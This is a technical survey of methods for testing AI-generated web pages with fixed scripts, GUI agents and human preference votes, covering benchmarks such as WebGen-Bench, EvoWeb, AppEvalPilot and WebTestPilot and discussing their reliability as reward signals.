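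When a test fails, either the page or the script may be wrong. Fixed rules decide the clearer cases. The page is at fault if it lacks a required identifier or uses it twice, or if a required button is hidden or disabled after all the earlier steps have succeeded. The script is at fault if it crashes before the first action or refers to an element outside the specification. A language model examines the run and decides ambiguous cases, such as a message that never appears, which could mean that the page is broken or that the test is too strict. The system repairs only the part at fault and tries again, for up to four rounds.

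It keeps a sample only if every test passes and the new page's screenshots average at least 90% similarity to the recorded ones. Of the 2,058 tasks, 1,736 (84%) met both conditions.

Repairing the scripts accounted for most of the increase in the pass rate. In a trial on 249 tasks, 15.7% of samples passed when the test writer didn't have the page's code and scripts weren't repaired. Giving the test writer the code raised this to 28.9%, and adding repair raised it to 91.2%. Of the 210 failures in the basic version, 99 were ambiguous, so a failed first-draft test is weak evidence against a page. However, the system can change what a script checks during repair, so a sample might pass because its test has become easier.

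### Test results as a training reward

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, in two stages. First, it learned to imitate the 1,736 verified pages. Then it practised by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. For each recording, it wrote 32 candidate pages. The test script ran on each of them, and the reward was

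reward = 0.5 × (share of checks passed) + 0.5 × (average visual similarity)

A page that passes 8 of 10 checks with a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.85. Training compares each reward with the average for the model's 32 attempts at the same task and reinforces only the pages that score above it. Running a script is also much faster than having a GUI agent check each page.

The team tested the result on *IWR-Bench* and on Vision2Web, a benchmark of 193 web development tasks. All scores are out of 100.

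| Model | *IWR-Bench* function | *IWR-Bench* appearance | *IWR-Bench* combined | Vision2Web combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 20.6 | 34.1 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| After imitation only | 15.8 | 38.6 | 22.6 | 34.8 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 31.5 | 42.7 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
| After both stages | 46.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.8 | 65.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
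| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.0 | 65.5 | 75.7 | 57.2 |

Training by imitation alone improved the pages' appearance but made them work less well. A page's code can resemble a good example almost everywhere and still have one wrong line that disables a button. Imitation penalises that line only slightly, while running the tests penalises the error directly.

The gain in function doesn't come only from learning the identifiers, because *IWR-Bench* finds controls from plain-language descriptions. It's harder to tell how much better scripts are than other rewards. Two earlier methods that used model-based checks, WebGen-Agent and WebGen-R1, scored about 18 on *IWR-Bench* with the same base model, below the model's score before training. But *InterWebCoder* trained on the benchmark's task, rebuilding a page from a recorded session, while WebGen-Agent was designed for repeated rounds of feedback and revision.

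### The cost of agreed identifiers

The scripts find elements by test IDs, which are labels in the code that users never see. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B included only 6.9% of the required IDs and passed 0.75% of the test steps, although 97.5% of its pages were complete and could run. The same model scored 20.6 for function on *IWR-Bench*. Most of its failures under the scripts were therefore probably due to missing test IDs.

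Training on 200 mixed-length examples raised the share of required IDs present to 85.8% and the pass rate to 14.1%, but only 22.5% of pages had every required ID. Xiao and colleagues give the ID text double weight during the imitation stage because it makes up less than 1% of the code and the model would otherwise tend to learn it poorly. During reinforcement learning, the model receives the screenshots but not the specification, so it has to reproduce the naming patterns it learned from the examples.

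That works when there is a recorded session to copy. With a free-form request, nobody knows in advance whether the page will have a date field, a calendar or a list of free appointments, so there is no fixed set of elements to name. A developer could put a few identifiers in the request, such as one for the control that completes a booking, and leave the rest of the design open. This would constrain the page less than a full specification, but it would reveal to the coding model which functions the test will cover. The identifiers can't be used to test pages that people have already voted on, because the code for those pages was written without them.

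### When a fixed script is enough

A fixed script is enough to test a function if someone can state the expected result before seeing the page and every acceptable page has the necessary controls under names the script can find. A rebuild of an existing application can meet both conditions, and so can a form whose specification gives the controls' names. A booking page made from a one-line request usually meets only the first, because it's clear that a booking should be saved but not which controls the patient will use. Testing that page requires something that can look at the screen and find the controls. If two pages pass all the same tests, choosing between them requires other evidence.

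## Testing an interface with an agent that operates it

A GUI agent works from what is on the screen, so it can run the same test on two pages with different designs. For example, it can move a booking form to its second step whether the button reads "Next", "Continue" or shows only an arrow. The procedure has six steps: deploy the page in isolation, derive test cases from the request, choose an interaction policy (the rule that picks each action), act and observe, record the session, and give a verdict.

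### Deploying the page in isolation

Each test should start from a known state. If an earlier session booked tomorrow's first appointment, the next session will find a different list of times. Chi and colleagues run each website in its own browser context, with separate cookies and storage, so that nothing one site saves in the browser can affect another.

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests coding models on web applications that grow over ten successive requests, and opens a fresh browser session for every test. This clears only data held in the browser, so bookings stored on a server would remain. For a fuller reset, *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system that tests web applications against written requirements, starts a new copy of the application and restores its database before each test. It runs the tests one at a time. With these resets, a test of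 whether a booking survives a reload has to make the booking and reload the page in the same session.

Some generated sites never start, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for testing generated websites with an agent, gives no credit for any test case on such a site. This affected 38.6% of the test cases for OpenAI's o3-mini. Chi and colleagues keep only sites that build successfully in their preference data, so their results don't cover this kind of failure.

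### Deriving test cases from the request

A language model usually drafts the test cases, and the main choice is how much people check them. GPT-4o drafted those for *WebGen-Bench*, and two doctoral students revised them all. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced AppEvalPilot, a testing agent that writes 15 to 20 test cases per project with no human review. This suits requests that nobody has seen before, but a test case can be too specific. In one example from the paper, a test case required that clicking a research paper's title open its details. The site used a "Read more" link instead, so the agent marked a working feature as failed.

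*EvoWeb* has several safeguards against such mistakes. Its tests refer only to elements and values specified in the request. The request also includes sample data, so the expected result can be exact. In one request, a user wants to pin favourite links to the top of a group and have unpinned links return to their old places. The test checks where an unpinned link ends up, which catches a simpler version that moves it to the bottom. To make sure the tests were fair, Nukrai and colleagues pooled the runs of the five strongest coding models and confirmed that at least two runs had earned full marks on each test.

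An evaluator can also let the agent explore freely, without the list. Chi and colleagues do this in their preference experiments, giving the agent the user's request and telling it to use the application as a real user might. A free session can reveal faults that nobody thought to list, and it's closer to what voters do. But the agent may try the filters on one page and the search box on the other, which makes the sessions hard to compare. With a list, the agent tries the same functions on both pages, provided the evaluator writes the list from the request before seeing either page.

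A list of requirements also makes the agent's job easier. Chi and colleagues gave models a list of requirements for generated games, some of which the games did not meet. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 71.1% of the unmet requirements when it could play the game and 63.0% when it could only inspect the code. Without a list, the models did poorly at finding unmet requirements with either method.

### Choosing an interaction policy

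Chi and colleagues define three policies. Here o is a screenshot, a is an action, i is the agent's instructions, and the numbers count steps from 0 to T:

```
iterative   a_t  is drawn from  P( i, the session so far )      at every step t
one-shot    (a_0, a_1, ..., a_T)  =  P( i, o_0, source code )   once, at the start
heuristic   a_t  is drawn at random from  C(o_t)                at every step t
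```

P is the model that chooses, and C(o_t) is the set of controls available on the current screen. The one-shot policy uses the source code only if the evaluator has it.

| Policy | Model queries for 30 steps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Up to 30 | Functions it doesn't try before the limit, and events between two screenshots |
| One-shot | 1 | Anything that depends on a screen it failed to predict |
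| Heuristic | 0 | Anything that needs a sensible entry or a particular order of actions |

An iterative agent can respond to unexpected results. If clicking "Confirm" does nothing, it can wait, try again, or look for an error message further down the page. A one-shot agent has to decide in advance where to click on screens it has never seen. If the second step of the form puts "Confirm" 50 pixels lower than the agent expected, the click lands on empty space, and the result looks the same as if the button were broken. Source code helps the agent predict the layout, but it isn't enough to determine what a server will send back. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for training coding models, uses an interactive judge for web pages, and Chi and colleagues class its method as one-shot.

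For each action, the heuristic policy of Chi and colleagues scrolls down with probability 0.12 and otherwise picks a visible, enabled control at random. If the control is a text field, it types a random phrase from a small fixed vocabulary. If the second step of the booking form has only two fields and two buttons, the policy clicks "Confirm" 22% of the time (0.88 × ¼) and "Back" equally often, whether or not the fields are full. It may not even reach that step, because the phrases it types are not dates. If both booking pages require a date on the first step, the policy could spend the whole session there on each page and find no difference between them.

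*GUITestScape* separately labels whether an agent reached the relevant part of an app, triggered the defect and detected it. A random policy often fails to reach the defect, while an iterative agent may trigger it but overlook the result. In the preference experiments, iterative sessions generally gave judges the most useful evidence.

### Acting and observing

The agent needs a screenshot of the page, the page's structure, or both. A screenshot correctly leaves out a button covered by a banner, since a user couldn't see it either. It's also the only useful view of a game that draws its scene as one picture. The structure gives exact text and includes content below the edge of the window, but it can list elements that no user can see. AppEvalPilot uses both screenshots and the accessibility tree, a description of the page's controls that browsers provide for screen readers.

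Agents also differ in how they specify an action. Chi and colleagues' agent gives the pixel coordinates of each click. This is close to using a mouse, but a click can miss its target if the coordinates are slightly off. WebVoyager, the web-browsing agent behind both *WebGen-Bench* and *EvoWeb*, avoids this problem by drawing a number on each control in the screenshot and having the model choose one. *WebTestPilot* combines the two methods. One model estimates where the target is, and another chooses among the numbered controls in a crop around that point.

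AppEvalPilot writes short Python programs that move the mouse and press keys. A single program can fill in a whole form, but the agent doesn't see what happens between the program's actions. Code that runs inside the browser is riskier for testing because it can bypass the interface. A script that sent the booking straight to the server wouldn't reveal that the "Confirm" button didn't work. Chi and colleagues forbid their agent to read or change any files, so it has to work through the mouse and keyboard.

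The available actions limit what the agent can test. The agent used by Nukrai and colleagues only clicks and types, so after checking about 200 test runs by hand, they left out tests of hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation. A page where none of these work could still get a full score.

Timing matters most in games. In a space shooter that AppEvalPilot tested, the scene had changed by the time the agent decided to fire. Chi and colleagues avoid this by freezing the game while the model thinks and letting it run for up to half a second after each action. This lets the agent test the rules, but it can't tell whether the game is too fast for a person.

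Every session also needs a step limit. Lu and colleagues allow 15 interactions for each test case, while Chi and colleagues allow 30 steps for a whole website. A limit per test case prevents one long form from using up the steps needed for other tests, whereas a session limit lets the agent decide how to divide its steps, and the agent may stop early if it has nothing left to try. Nukrai and colleagues keep each test to about six operations, which suits quick checks but rules out long workflows.

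### Recording the session and giving a verdict

Chi and colleagues record each action, the screenshot that followed it, the cursor's position, any keys held down, whether the action ran, and a one-sentence reason from the agent. AppEvalPilot must support each verdict with a sentence of evidence.

The systems use different verdict scales. AppEvalPilot uses pass, fail or uncertain, the judge in Chi and colleagues' game tests uses working, broken or unverifiable, and *WebGen-Bench* uses yes, partial or no. "Partial" means that the page did some of what it should, while "uncertain" means that the agent didn't get enough evidence to decide. An agent that reaches the step limit in *WebGen-Bench* still has to choose one of the three answers, so a "no" can mean that it ran out of steps.

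When AppEvalPilot's results are scored, an uncertain verdict counts as a fail, so a page may lose points for the agent's mistake. Leaving uncertain cases out would inflate the score of a page that is hard to operate, because its most difficult tests would be dropped. Reporting the share of uncertain verdicts next to the pass rate avoids having to choose between the two.

### One test case on page B

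Take the test case "Book the first free time tomorrow", with the expected result that the page confirms the booking. An iterative agent might run it on page B like this:

| Action | What the agent does | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Clicks the date field and types tomorrow's date | The date in the field |
| 3 | Clicks the first time in the list | That time highlighted |
| 4 | Clicks "Next" | The second step, with empty name and phone fields |
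| 5–6 | Clicks the name field and types a name | The name in the field |
| 7–8 | Clicks the phone field and types a number | The number in the field |
| 9 | Clicks "Confirm" | No change |
| 10 | Waits two seconds | No change |
| 11 | Clicks the middle of "Confirm" again | No change |

The verdict is "fail" because two clicks on the button had no visible effect. The wait makes a slow server a less likely explanation, and the recorded coordinates show that the clicks landed on the button. If the trace had no coordinates and the agent had clicked only once, "uncertain" would be the better verdict. On page A, a confirmation appears after action 9 and the test passes.

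An agent could still wrongly pass the page because it has a button called "Confirm". AppEvalPilot instructs the agent to carry out the operation and not to judge a function by its label.

This session doesn't reach page B's other two faults, which need test cases of their own.

### Checklist testing in WebGen-Bench and EvoWeb

*WebGen-Bench* has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, between 4 and 11 per request. For a skill-sharing site, one task is to search for users with a particular skill, and the expected result is a list of users who have it. A site's score is

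accuracy = (number of "yes" + ½ × number of "partial") / number of test cases

Of the checklist's 647 test cases, 339 test functions, 186 test how the site displays data, and 122 test its design, such as whether it uses the requested colours. In 2025, sites built by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.0% on design and 17.1% on functions, so a high design score did not show that a site worked.

Lu and colleagues compared the agent's verdicts with manual testing for three sets of websites, and the two matched on 86.1% to 94.4% of test cases. However, the human testers answered "no" to between 58% and 70% of the test cases in each set, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched them that often.

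Models have improved a great deal since then. The best general-purpose model in the original tests, DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.8%. *EvoWeb*, published in October 2026, starts from 32 of the same requests and adds nine more to each. Claude Fable 5 averages 89.7% on its tests. The tests differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But most of the functions a judge checks now work, so its main job is to find the few that fail.

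The human audit of *EvoWeb* gives a better idea of how well an agent can test an interface. The agent used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Engineers reviewed 300 of its test runs without seeing its verdicts, and their verdicts matched the agent's in 87.7% of cases. Always answering "pass" would have matched the engineers in 70.7%. Of the 62 tests that the engineers marked as failed, the agent marked 48 as failed, gave half marks to 7 and passed 7.

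The agent's agreement with the engineers depended heavily on whether the trace contained enough evidence. The engineers could decide 261 cases from the screenshots and recorded actions, and the agent matched them on 95.0% of those. They had to open the application to decide the other 39, where agreement fell to 38.5%. An evaluator with little time for manual checks should probably use it on traces that leave the outcome unclear.

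### RealDevWorld and AppEvalPilot

RealDevWorld, which Bian and colleagues released in August 2025, consists of a set of tasks called RealDevBench and the agent AppEvalPilot. Half of the 194 tasks are display sites such as portfolios, 18.6% are data analysis, 17.0% are games, and 14.4% are data dashboards. Each task has a short description, a list of features, and sometimes files to use, such as images or a spreadsheet. One task is to build a page of social media links with a profile picture, category filters, a light and dark theme, and a QR code.

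AppEvalPilot turns the description and features into test cases, drawing on general knowledge of the field, such as how games of that type usually work. It then carries them out with four commands. "Open" starts an application, "Run" executes a short program of mouse and keyboard actions, "Tell" reports a result, and "Stop" ends the session. It revises its plan during the test, for instance when a control isn't in the expected place.

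To validate the agent, Bian and colleagues had Lovable, a commercial website generator, build projects for 49 of the tasks. Professional software testers then assessed each project in two ways. Three carried out AppEvalPilot's test cases by hand. Three also judged whether each feature on the list worked, using tests they had devised, and a senior tester reviewed the results. A project's human score is the share of its features that work.

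| System | Average feature score | Correlation with human feature scores | Accuracy on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 0.74 | – | – |
| AppEvalPilot | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Browser-Use | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| WebVoyager with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| UI-TARS | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 1 means the agent's scores rise and fall exactly in line with human scores, and 0 means no relation. If each of the 49 projects counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.75 to 0.91 for AppEvalPilot and 0.36 to 0.74 for Browser-Use, a general-purpose web agent. AppEvalPilot's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

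The human testers passed 65% of the test cases, so a judge that passed everything would have an accuracy of 0.65. Most systems other than AppEvalPilot scored only about ten points higher. AppEvalPilot's accuracy was 0.92, but it passed 74% of the test cases, nine points more than the testers did. Almost all of its errors must therefore have been cases that it passed and the testers failed, unless the two averages weight the projects differently. The paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as "up to 87%" without explaining the difference.

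Part of AppEvalPilot's advantage comes from its test cases. Bian and colleagues gave Browser-Use the requirements and left it to plan its own tests. They report that the other systems' results improved by 0.17 on average with AppEvalPilot's test cases. So the comparison measures test planning as well as skill at operating a page.

### How AppEvalPilot compares with static scoring

Bian and colleagues also scored the same 49 projects without operating them. In one method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the source code and marked each feature out of 100, and a mark above 75 counted as a pass. In the other, it rated screenshots using the appearance prompt from *WebGen-Bench*. On average, the code scores were about 2.8 times as far from the human scores as AppEvalPilot's were, and the visual scores were about 3.3 times as far.

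These are weak versions of static judging. The code judge's prompt includes an instruction to give minimal scores based on high standards, which would push its scores below those of testers who only checked whether a feature worked. The visual judge's prompt is mainly about how good a page looks, so a poor match between its scores and whether features work is to be expected. A static judge with the same test cases and a neutral prompt would have been a fairer comparison, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

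The choice of evaluation method can change which website generator scores higher. On 54 tasks, Bolt scored higher than Lovable for code (0.69 to 0.58) and slightly higher for appearance (0.50 to 0.47), but Lovable scored well ahead on AppEvalPilot (0.74 to 0.54). Lovable's sites probably did work better, as the AppEvalPilot scores suggest, but the human scores can't confirm this because they cover only Lovable's projects.

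That reliance on one generator weakens the validation more generally, because an agent that works well on Lovable's layouts may have more trouble with another generator's. The tasks also come with a list of features, which a real user's one-line request does not. The accuracy of 0.92 applies only to test cases that AppEvalPilot wrote, so it doesn't reflect functions the agent left out of its tests. The correlation of 0.85 is stronger evidence, because the testers devised their own tests for the features.

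A project in which every feature works gets a human score of 1 no matter how it looks, so neither figure measures preference. In *WebDevJudge*, where the labels are preferences, a GUI agent working alone did worse than the strongest static judges. Chi and colleagues attribute this to errors in planning and carrying out the tests.

### Working out expected results that nobody stated

Many test cases specify only part of the expected result. One might require that a product be in the cart after the user clicks "Add to Cart". A page that added the product but also deleted a laptop already in the cart would meet this requirement. A human tester would notice the missing laptop, but an agent that checks only the specified result would pass the page.

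*WebTestPilot* tries to infer such unstated expectations from what happened earlier in the session. It first splits a requirement into steps, each with a condition that should hold before the action, the action itself, and a result that should hold afterwards. A language model then looks for connections with earlier screens and writes the checks as short pieces of code. In the shopping example, the checks amount to:

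```
items after     =  items before  +  the camera
subtotal after  =  subtotal before  +  price of the camera × quantity
```

To compare the current screen with an earlier one, *WebTestPilot* has to know which earlier screen showed the same cart. It searches its record for the page with the most similar structure, then asks a model whether the two screenshots show the same page. Next, it extracts the product names, quantities and prices from both screens, and ordinary code compares them. Because *WebTestPilot* keeps the earlier screens, it can go back for a price when it needs one, whereas an agent that keeps plain-text notes has to decide in advance what to write down and can't recover a price it left out.

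The same approach could find the lost entry on page B. The agent could infer, without being told, that the date after pressing "Back" should equal the date before pressing "Next", and a comparison would show that the two don't match.

Teoh and colleagues tested *WebTestPilot* on four established open-source applications, including a web shop and an invoicing tool. They wrote 100 requirements and added one bug for each, modelled on bugs that users had reported. *WebTestPilot* had a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the bugs it reported were real, and a recall of 0.96, meaning that it found 96% of the real bugs. PinATA, an earlier testing agent that also checks results, had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.69.

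The checks explain only part of the difference. In a separate trial, PinATA completed 8% of the tests and *WebTestPilot* completed 99%, so many of PinATA's false alarms may have come from failing to operate the application. Of 23 real bugs taken from the projects' own records, *WebTestPilot* found 22 and PinATA found 15. Only one of PinATA's misses was due to lost information from earlier screens, while four came from the model misreading detailed pages.

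*WebTestPilot* also found eight bugs in an unfinished warehouse system at China Mobile. Five were errors in the data, such as a warehouse menu that didn't match the warehouses in the system. A menu like that looks normal until someone compares it with another screen.

The system depends on complete requirements. With GPT-4.1, it completed every test in one trial when given the original wording. It completed 93% after the researchers added typing errors and informal words. The figure fell to 70% when they removed a tenth of the sentences, summarised the requirements, or rewrote them in another style. A request such as "make me a booking page" contains far less detail than any of these versions, so a person or another model would first have to write the steps.

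An inferred expectation can also be wrong. If a shop gives a discount on the second item, the subtotal should rise by less than the camera's price, and the check above would report a bug in a working page. In a comparison of two shops, that mistake would count against the shop that offers the discount.

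## Recorded human sessions and votes as preference evidence

An agent can test whether a booking page works, but developers need evidence from people to learn which of two working pages users prefer. Most of this evidence consists of votes that users cast after trying both pages. A few platforms also record what users do before they vote.

### From a prompt to a vote

LMArena (now called Arena) opened WebDev Arena in December 2024. A user enters a request such as "Build a simple chess game", and two language models with hidden names each write a web application. The user tries both and then chooses A, B, "tie" or "both bad".

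Users voted "both bad" in 18% of the contest's votes and chose an ordinary tie in 7.8%, so about seven in ten ties were rejections of both pages. LMArena attributes many of these rejections to code that didn't compile or relied on missing libraries. Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so a reward model can't learn from a "both bad" vote that both pages are poor.

Many users also picked a sample request instead of writing their own. The most popular one, for a clone of a code editor, came up 4,189 times. Removing duplicates cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but barely changed the ranking of models. Duplicates probably matter more for a reward model, because its training data would contain far too many code editors and chess boards.

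InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* (2025) reported the launch of Code Arena, WebDev Arena's successor, in November 2025. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, the coding models now create and edit files over many steps while the user watches each application take shape in a live preview. Voters consider whether the application works, how easy it is to use, how closely it follows the request, and how good it looks. LMArena began a new leaderboard because users had cast the old votes under different conditions. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) listed 66,698 votes on 31 models by 16 December 2025.

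A live preview also lets voters see which model finishes first, and some may favour the faster one. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a similar platform for code in ten languages, avoids this by showing neither result until both are ready. LMArena stores the delay with each vote, so an analyst could at least check for the effect.

As LMArena describes it, the rest of Code Arena's log covers the coding model's actions, snapshots of its files, the model version and the environment, but not the voter's clicks. The preference dataset that Chi and colleagues drew from Code Arena also lacks these clicks. Its human evidence consists of the request, the vote and the time taken, while its interaction traces were generated afterwards by GUI agents and random clicking on the same pages.

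### Votes, reasons and complaints

Votes, written reasons and complaints are explicit evidence because users give them deliberately as judgements. A vote records which page someone preferred but not why, so a vote against a page could be about a "Confirm" button that doesn't work or the colour of the header.

Written reasons partly fill that gap. In *DesignPref*, an earlier paper on their study of 20 designers, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) grouped the reasons given for evenly split pairs into recurring disagreements. The designers disagreed about colour, density, decorative images, and whether a screen should emphasise one main action or keep more features visible.

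*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* compared four ways of collecting feedback from 21 designers: ranking two screens, writing comments, drawing annotations on a screen, and editing the design directly. A language model produced the improved version from the comments and annotations. Six researchers judged the pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better. They agreed with 49.2% of the rankings, 57.3% of the pairs made from comments, 63.6% from annotations, and 76.1% from edits.

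In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, each edit took almost three and a half minutes to collect, while designers gave nearly five rankings a minute. The pairs also differed in difficulty, because ranked pairs contained two screens that had both passed a quality filter, whereas edited pairs contained a screen and its improved copy. The paper therefore doesn't establish that designers are less reliable when they rank.

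Complaints are useful because they point to a particular fault. Chi and colleagues built their set of game requirements from 67 sessions in which users asked an agent for a game and then for changes. If a user complained that the player fell through platforms, the requirement was that the player can stand on them. A language model extracted the complaints, and people checked the results, which gave 323 broken requirements.

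The evidence for the 89 working requirements is weaker. They come from earlier complaints that the user either confirmed as fixed or didn't raise again. A user who didn't raise a complaint again may have given up on it rather than seen it fixed, so the human check matters more for these labels.

### Implicit evidence and its two readings

Implicit evidence is behaviour that an analyst interprets as a judgement, although the user didn't intend it as one. It requires no effort from users and is available even when they don't vote. However, each signal has at least two plausible interpretations.

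| Signal | Reading in the page's favour | Reading against it |
|---|---|---|
| Long use | The user is interested and keeps exploring | The user can't work out how to finish |
| Repeated clicks on a control that seems dead | The control works, but the result is slow or off screen | The control is broken and the user is frustrated |
| Undo or "Back" | The user feels safe trying things out | The page did something the user didn't want |
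| Leaving early | The user got what they came for | The user gave up |

Suppose a voter books an appointment on page A in 40 seconds, then spends 90 seconds on page B pressing "Confirm" and looking for an error message. Treating longer use as a sign of preference would favor page B. The same rule might work well for comparing two games, because people tend to stop playing the duller one sooner.

A log of clicks and server requests can show whether a "Confirm" button does anything, in a human session as in an agent's. The log is less helpful for explaining why someone pressed "Undo", because a careful tester may press it just to see whether it works.

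According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which studies feedback to recommendation systems, researchers usually treat implicit feedback as positive. That makes some sense for a video someone chose to watch, but in a vote between two pages, the platform asks the user to try both, so opening a page isn't evidence that the user likes it. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small changes to an interface can alter the amount and type of implicit feedback. This is a particular problem for page comparisons, because the two interfaces always differ. Page B might get more clicks only because its form has more steps.

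### Do these signals predict the vote?

There is little direct evidence. The most relevant records come from *BigCodeArena*, which logs the time of each click, key press, scroll and window resize. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 5,557 sessions and found that 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Sessions with React applications averaged 6.2 clicks and 12.0 key events.

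One example shows how a user's aim can change within a conversation. The user asked for an event planner, then filled in its form with placeholder text to see whether it would create an event. They then called the design boring and asked for more colour and emojis. In the new version, they entered a fuller description and checked that the event appeared in the list. A log of clicks and keystrokes would look much the same in both rounds, even though the user was unhappy with the first design.

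Zhuo and colleagues don't test whether any of these actions predict the vote, and they leave the use of the recordings to future work.

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) used a method called PULSE to study people working with OpenHands, a coding agent. They asked users for a rating out of five stars each time the agent stopped, but only about 5% of more than 36,000 sessions received one. They then trained models to predict the rating from 15 features, including the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent had submitted code to the project.

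The best correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.29, so the predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings. A language model given the whole session did worse, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23. Submitting code, an apparently clear sign of success, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the rating. The features leave out time spent and edits, which Chen and colleagues note may not track satisfaction consistently.

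The message counts are an ambiguous signal. Users who saw the agent's plan sent more messages, which Chen and colleagues interpret as engagement. They interpret the 32% drop in messages with GPT-5 as users giving up. But in the 20 low-rated sessions they read, a high message count often meant repeated attempts to fix the same failure.

Weak predictions can still help to compare averages. PULSE estimates the mean rating for each version of the agent as

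mean of actual ratings + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ depends on how closely predictions follow ratings, and the subtraction corrects for a model that is consistently too generous or too harsh. With plenty of unrated sessions and the best λ, the confidence interval is √(1 − r²) times its original width, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.29 would make the interval about 4% narrower. Chen and colleagues report an average narrowing of 39.5%, which would require a correlation of about 0.8, so the overall correlation of 0.29 can't explain the gain by itself. A more precise average also doesn't provide a reliable label for one session, and a reward model needs labels for individual pairs.

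Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, come closest to predicting a choice between two outputs. They tracked the mouse movements of paid workers comparing two written answers, and tracked their gaze through their webcams. On 695 comparisons, models that read only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time. A model with mouse and gaze features reached 64.2%, and one without gaze reached 62.7%.

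The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With all the features, accuracy was 60.7%.

People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. This may not carry over to interfaces, where extra time can mean something is broken. A study of interfaces would need to record people using both pages, predict their votes from the page alone and then with the recording added, and test on new users. Even if the recordings improved the predictions, a reward model that needed them couldn't score a new page until somebody had used it.

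### How noisy the votes are

Li and colleagues measured the noise in WebDev Arena's public votes while building *WebDevJudge*. They started with 10,501 votes, removed unclear requests and pages that didn't run, and had two experts judge 100 of the remaining pairs again. They then tried rubrics on 50 pairs. Each rubric was a checklist of yes-or-no criteria written for a specific request.

| Comparison | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
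|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and the original vote, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Annotators with rubrics written by people | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators with rubrics written by a language model | 90.0% | 95.1% |

On decided pairs, the experts agreed with each other much more often than with the public voters. Either the voters made more careless choices, or the experts shared standards that the voters didn't. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the original voters to judge the same pairs again would help, because careless choices would change more often than real preferences.

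*BigCodeArena* has no such gap. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of its comparisons again, matching the original votes on 80.4% and 86.0% and each other on 83.2%. Zhuo and colleagues also give these rates corrected for chance, and the two sets of figures together imply that guessing would produce about 50% agreement, as it would with two equally common answers. The rates therefore probably exclude ties, which makes 77.4% a fairer comparison than the 53.0% in the table.

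The remaining difference may come from the voters. *BigCodeArena*'s voters included 15 volunteers who had programming experience and written guidelines, and the analysis covered only conversations with at least two requests. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to how people used the programs. Often both programs ran but handled inputs and errors differently, so people who tried different things reached different verdicts.

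### Do rubrics remove noise or replace taste?

Each rubric in *WebDevJudge* is a tree with three main branches, covering the purpose of the request, the page's static quality and its behaviour in use. The leaves are yes-or-no tests, and their results add up to an overall score. For the booking page, one test might be whether the form rejects yesterday's date.

Some of the gain comes from reduced noise, because the checklist makes both annotators try the past date. Most of it comes from ties. In the table, agreement rose by 27 points with ties included but by only about 4 without them. Annotators seem to have already agreed on most clear winners, and the rubric gave them a common standard for calling two pages equal.

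But the high agreement figures compare annotators with each other, not with the people who cast the original votes. Two annotators who follow the same rubric will tend to agree even if it leaves out what users care about. Li and colleagues used rubrics written by a language model for most of the benchmark, where agreement on a final sample was 89.7%. Their labels therefore partly reflect the model's criteria for a good page.

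A rubric's author has to take a side on matters of taste or leave them out. A test for an uncluttered layout, for example, penalizes pages that suit people who want every option in view. Peng and colleagues found that such differences in taste, which a shared rubric would discard, are consistent enough to learn. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than a model trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group.

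*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* cites two earlier studies in which designers followed a rubric and still disagreed widely. The paper suggests that rigid rubrics are poorly suited to subjective judgements. Yes-or-no tests of behaviour probably produce more agreement than general criteria such as good visual hierarchy, because two people can press the same button and see the same result.

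A reward model meant to predict users' choices should be trained with the original votes as labels, and the rubric results should be stored separately. If a page fails the booking test but wins the vote, the voter may have missed the fault or cared more about something else. Replacing the vote with the rubric result would hide such cases.

### How ArenaWebdevPreferences was built

Chi and colleagues handled noise differently in ArenaWebdevPreferences, their set of 6,858 pairs from Code Arena. They kept users' votes as labels and filtered out the pairs they trusted least. All the votes date from July 2026.

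| Filter | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| No ties | Pairs that users found equally good or equally bad |
| Both sites build successfully | Failures that would have decided the vote at once |
| Both use one React template | Other frameworks and plain HTML pages |
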